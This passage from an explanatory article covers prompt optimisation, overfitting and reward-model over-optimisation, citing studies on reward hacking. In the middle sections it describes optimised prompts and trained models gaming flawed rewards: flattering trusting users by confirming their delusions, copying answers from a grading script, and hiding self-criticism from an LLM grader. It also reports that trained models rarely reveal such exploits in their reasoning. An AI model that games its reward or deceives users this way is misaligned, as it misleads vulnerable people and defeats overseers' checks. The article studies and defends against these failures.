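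This failure shows when the answer adds details that aren't in the user's text or leaves out details that are. A judge who sees only the rewritten prompt will miss the error, since the answer fits that prompt. A program can prevent the error by sending only the instruction to the rewriter and attaching the user's text unchanged afterwards. Where the instruction and the text are hard to separate, the program could compare names, numbers and quotations before and after rewriting, and use the original prompt if any are missing.

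### Gains that shrink on new questions

A prompt can also make real gains on the questions used to develop it but do less well on others. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, measured how much of the gain lasts. GPT-5 rewrote prompts for two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, in up to three rounds. The tasks covered law, general knowledge, mathematics, privacy and following instructions.

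In the 17 runs that returned a new prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the validation questions and 5.2 on test questions that GPT-5 had never seen. About two thirds of the gain carried over to the test questions. (Mitra and Mahmud also give this share as 61%, but their averages imply 66%.) Validation accuracy rose in 12 of the runs, but in three of those, the number of correct test answers fell by one. The drop from validation to test differed greatly between tasks. On the general-knowledge questions, the average gain was 2.9 points on validation and 2.6 on the test. On the other tasks, it was 15.0 and 8.9.

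The shrinkage probably has two causes. GPT-5 saw validation questions whose results had changed, so it could write instructions that suited those questions. In nine of the 17 runs, the program also returned whichever prompt had the highest validation score, which favours lucky prompts. Suppose three prompts each have a true accuracy of 75%, and the program tests them on 25 questions. If their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 7 points too high on average. The real figure is probably lower, because the prompts tend to fail on the same questions.

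A related experiment with an earlier version of the optimiser shows how much seeing the questions can inflate a score. On a legal task about hearsay, accuracy on 64 test questions rose from 68.8% to 73.4% when the optimiser hadn't seen them. When it received the same questions as feedback, accuracy reached 95.3%.

Even a gain that lasts can hide new mistakes. With GPT-4.1 Mini, a new hearsay prompt raised validation accuracy from 76% to 96%. On the test, it corrected seven answers and turned six correct ones wrong, for a net gain of one question out of 49. Here are three of the test results:

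| Task and model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Chance of a split this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | 7 | 6 | 100% |
| General knowledge, GPT-4o-mini | 31 | 23 | about 34% |
| Following instructions, GPT-4.1 Mini | 12 | 2 | about 1% |

The last column assumes that the new prompt is as likely to break an answer as to fix one. Only the instruction-following result is hard to explain by chance.

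Some of these changes could come from the model's randomness instead of the prompt. To check, Mitra and Mahmud ran an unchanged prompt twice with GPT-4o-mini on 42 instruction-following questions, and one result changed. When they edited a prompt for the same model and questions, ten results changed. The two comparisons started from different prompts, but the gap suggests that the edit caused most of the changes.

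In a small test on the hearsay task, telling the optimiser which answers it had broken reduced the number of changed results from 5.2 to 3.1 per round, out of 25 questions it was working on. But test accuracy fell by more than 5 points with or without this information.

These tasks all have correct answers, but the same check works with preferences. The travel agent can set aside 30 real questions before she starts, then compare the old and new prompts' answers to each without knowing which is which. If the new prompt wins on 20 and loses on 10, she should read the 10 losses, because a slightly duller description of a beach matters much less than a wrong refund policy. If she keeps editing the prompt, she should test it on new questions, because the original 30 no longer count as unseen once she has used their results to choose a prompt.

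When choices are noisy, the winner is more likely to have won by luck. At the highest noise levels in Lin and colleagues' simulations, APOHF's way of choosing pairs lost its advantage. The agent can estimate how noisy her choices are by judging a few old pairs again with the order reversed.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Selection, revision and preference training often rely on a reward model, whose scores contain errors. *Over-optimisation* means raising the score past the point where people begin to like the answers less. *Reward hacking* is model behaviour that exploits a flaw in the score.

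Errors alone don't always have this effect. Suppose a score is the sum of real quality and an unrelated error, and both follow a normal distribution with the same spread. If the travel agent's program picks the highest-scoring response, on average half of that response's lead over the average response comes from quality and half from error. The score gain is twice the real improvement, but a larger pool still produces better answers.

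Real quality falls when a few responses have very large errors. Suppose one response in 200 confidently gives invented opening hours, and the reward model scores it 5 although its real quality is 0, the same as an average response. For all other responses, the score equals the real quality, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The program samples $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score:

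| Responses sampled | Average score | Average real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.26 | 1.13 |
| 50 | 2.86 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 3.49 | 1.52 |
| 1,000 | 4.99 | 0.02 |

A pool of five rarely contains a flawed response, so selection works well. A pool of 100 contains at least one about 39% of the time, and a pool of 1,000 almost always does. The score keeps rising as the pool grows, but real quality peaks at a few dozen responses and then falls to almost nothing.

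Training can do the same, because the formula for the RLHF optimum multiplies a response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, whether or not the reward $r$ reflects real quality. With $\beta$ at 1, responses with the invented opening hours rise from 0.5% of the total to 31%, and average real quality is 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.5, they make up 94%, and average real quality drops to 0.13. The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the damage, but it applies equally to exploits and real improvements.

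Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. When they optimised responses against a smaller model, its score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. They found that two formulas described the gold score well:

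$$R_{\text{selection}}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{training}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between selection and training and depend on the reward model. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the drift penalty. For selection, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and falls with further optimisation. Larger reward models and more preference data made the problem less severe.

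Best-of-$n$ selection moves away from the starting model slowly. Its KL divergence is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is 3.6 for 100 responses and 5.9 for 1,000, so ten times the computation adds only 2.3. Training has no such limit unless the company sets one, so it can go much further past the peak without using more computation per answer.

Those results are older, but recent work suggests that the problem remains. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that an imperfect score always loses some information about what people want, and that strong optimisation pushes models towards responses where the score is unreliable. It calls reward hacking inevitable under these conditions. That seems too strong for every flawed score, since quality never falls in the example with normal errors, but it is a reasonable warning about a reward model that has to judge unfamiliar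 responses.

Larger models and better prompts may not be enough to prevent reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed language models in simple grid-based games designed to expose flaws in a reward. The hacking persisted in models with up to 14 billion parameters, and changing the prompts didn't remove it. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models earned a reward for shifting another model's beliefs. Adding definitions of acceptable and unacceptable strategies to the prompt initially reduced use of the unacceptable ones by 6.2% per game for a 4-billion-parameter model and 13.8% for an 8-billion-parameter one. But the definitions didn't durably prevent hacking once training rewarded only the shift in beliefs. So a company that trains with a good prompt still has to fix the reward.

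One proposed fix, *IR$^3$* (2026), splits the reward into a legitimate part and a part that comes from exploiting flaws. It then trains the model on the legitimate part alone, or subtracts a penalty for the other part. It can also use the adjusted reward to pick the best of several samples. This helps only with flaws that the split identifies correctly, so exploiting an undiscovered flaw would still be rewarded.

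The clearest sign of over-optimisation is a rising score without a matching rise in how often people prefer the answers. Answers may also start to share a feature, such as the same opening or unnecessary length. Scoring the answers with a second reward model can help, but a model trained on the same comparisons may have the same flaws.

A better check is to collect new human comparisons at several strengths of optimisation. For the same questions, the agent could compare the reward model's picks from 5, 50 and 500 responses without knowing which is which. A company can do the same with versions of the model saved during training. If people stop preferring the more heavily optimised answers, the company should use an earlier version or collect preferences on the kind of response the model now produces. This takes many comparisons, so it is practical for a company but slow for one person.

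### Exploits in a readable prompt and in weights

When training teaches a model to exploit a flaw, the company may struggle to find out what the model learned, because the change is spread across the weights. An optimised prompt is at least readable. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) tests whether this makes exploits easier to find. Biddulph and Carroll gave the prompt optimiser GEPA and a reinforcement learning algorithm the same deliberately flawed rewards.

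The flaws were in three environments:

- *Hinted MMLU* consists of multiple-choice questions, half of which contain a hint towards a wrong answer. The reward favours following the hint when there is one and answering correctly when there isn't.
- *Targeted Sycophancy* has simulated users who ask about mistaken or speculative ideas. The reward favours agreeing with users who have trusted AI advice uncritically in the past, but not with sceptical ones.
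- *Word Chain* asks the model to link words through common phrases, as in "rock and roll" and "roll the dice", and to criticise its own links. An LLM grader reads the criticism, so admitting a weakness can lower the reward.

In the sycophancy environment, GEPA's prompt described the exploit openly. It instructed the model to decide from its notes whether the user was a "skeptic" or a "believer". The model was to explain the user's suspicion as stress or a mental error if they were a sceptic, and to confirm it with talk of surveillance and quantum technology if they were a believer.

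Biddulph and Carroll examined the trained models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In the sycophancy environment, this reasoning only sometimes showed that the model didn't share the user's belief, and very rarely mentioned sorting users by how trusting they were. In all three environments, prompts that led to frequent hacking usually described it, while trained models that hacked at similar rates mentioned it less consistently.

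The comparison somewhat favours prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll chose environments where a model can hack without working anything out in its chain of thought. They note that hacking a programming task usually takes planning, which makes the hack easier to see in the reasoning. Their result is most relevant to chat, where a model can decide to flatter someone without writing anything about it first.

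An LLM then deleted the parts of the prompt that described the exploit. The flawed reward generally fell, the reward for the intended behaviour rose, and hacking became less frequent. In the sycophancy example, the shortened prompt kept the advice to say there was no scientific evidence and to recommend therapy, but it no longer sorted the users. Nobody can edit a trained model's weights this easily, because the exploit isn't written in a sentence that can be deleted.

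In two of the three environments, training earned more reward than any optimised prompt. Showing GEPA some responses from a trained model narrowed the gap, even without that model's reasoning. In environments where the reward favours hacking, though, a higher reward partly means more hacking, so the prompts' lower reward isn't purely a disadvantage. If the reward had no such flaws, the same gap would be a real disadvantage of using a prompt.

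### What a readable prompt can leave out

An optimised prompt may not state everything that causes the behaviour, because the model's existing tendencies contribute too. In an early version of Word Chain, Biddulph and Carroll found that the model often left out the self-criticism before any optimisation, so GEPA could exploit this without adding an instruction. They had to make the original request for criticism more forceful before the hack could show up in the optimised prompt. Someone who reads only the optimised prompt would miss this kind of hack, so it is important to test the model with the original prompt as well.

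Harmless-looking words can also cause an exploit. In a few cases, the LLM deleted the main description of a hack from the prompt but left phrases that still encouraged it. An instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" made the model more likely to confirm users' delusions. On questions whose hint looked like a grading script, a line calling the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the answer from the script more often. The model still hacked less often than with the full prompt.

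Biddulph and Carroll reply that a person could probably notice the odd phrases by reading one prompt carefully. That is plausible for the jargon, but the phrase about the grading script looks harmless unless the reader knows what the questions contain. A more reliable test is to remove suspicious lines one at a time and measure the behaviour again. Running the search several times would also help, because an instruction that keeps appearing is more likely to reflect the reward than chance.

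Optimised prompts can be unreadable. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) showed that prompts in ordinary language can often be replaced by text that people can't understand but that makes the model behave in much the same way. Biddulph and Carroll don't expect this from GEPA, where an LLM writes the prompts, unless someone trains that LLM to write obscurely. A prompt rewriter is harder to inspect because the rule it follows is in its weights. Each rewrite is readable, but reading a hundred of them may not reveal what the rewriter will do with the next request.

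The experiments used rewards instead of human choices, but preferences can contain similar flaws. If the travel agent tends to click on confident answers, the prompt search may settle on an instruction never to mention uncertainty. She would see that line in the prompt and could delete it. If her company trained a model on thousands of similar clicks, the same habit might not show until the model confidently sent a customer to a museum that was closed. Corrupted feedback can also steer a prompt optimiser towards harmful instructions.

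### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely failure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt is much longer, or has limits that nobody requested | It games the criteria | Compare every requirement with the original, and judge answers on other qualities |
| More examples don't improve the prompt | The judge can't recognise better answers | Test the judge on pairs with a known winner |
| The answer includes facts missing from the user's text | The rewriter changed the material | Send it only the instruction, and attach the material unchanged |
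| The gain is much smaller on new questions | The prompt suits the development questions, or won by luck | Set questions aside, and count the answers it fixes and breaks |
| The reward model's score rises but people's preference doesn't | Over-optimisation | Collect human comparisons at several strengths of optimisation |
| A trained model treats similar users differently | It learned a hidden exploit | Change one detail about the user, or optimise a prompt on the same reward and read it |
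| Bad behaviour continues after someone deletes the instruction for it | Other wording causes it, or the model already did it | Test the original prompt, then remove lines one at a time |
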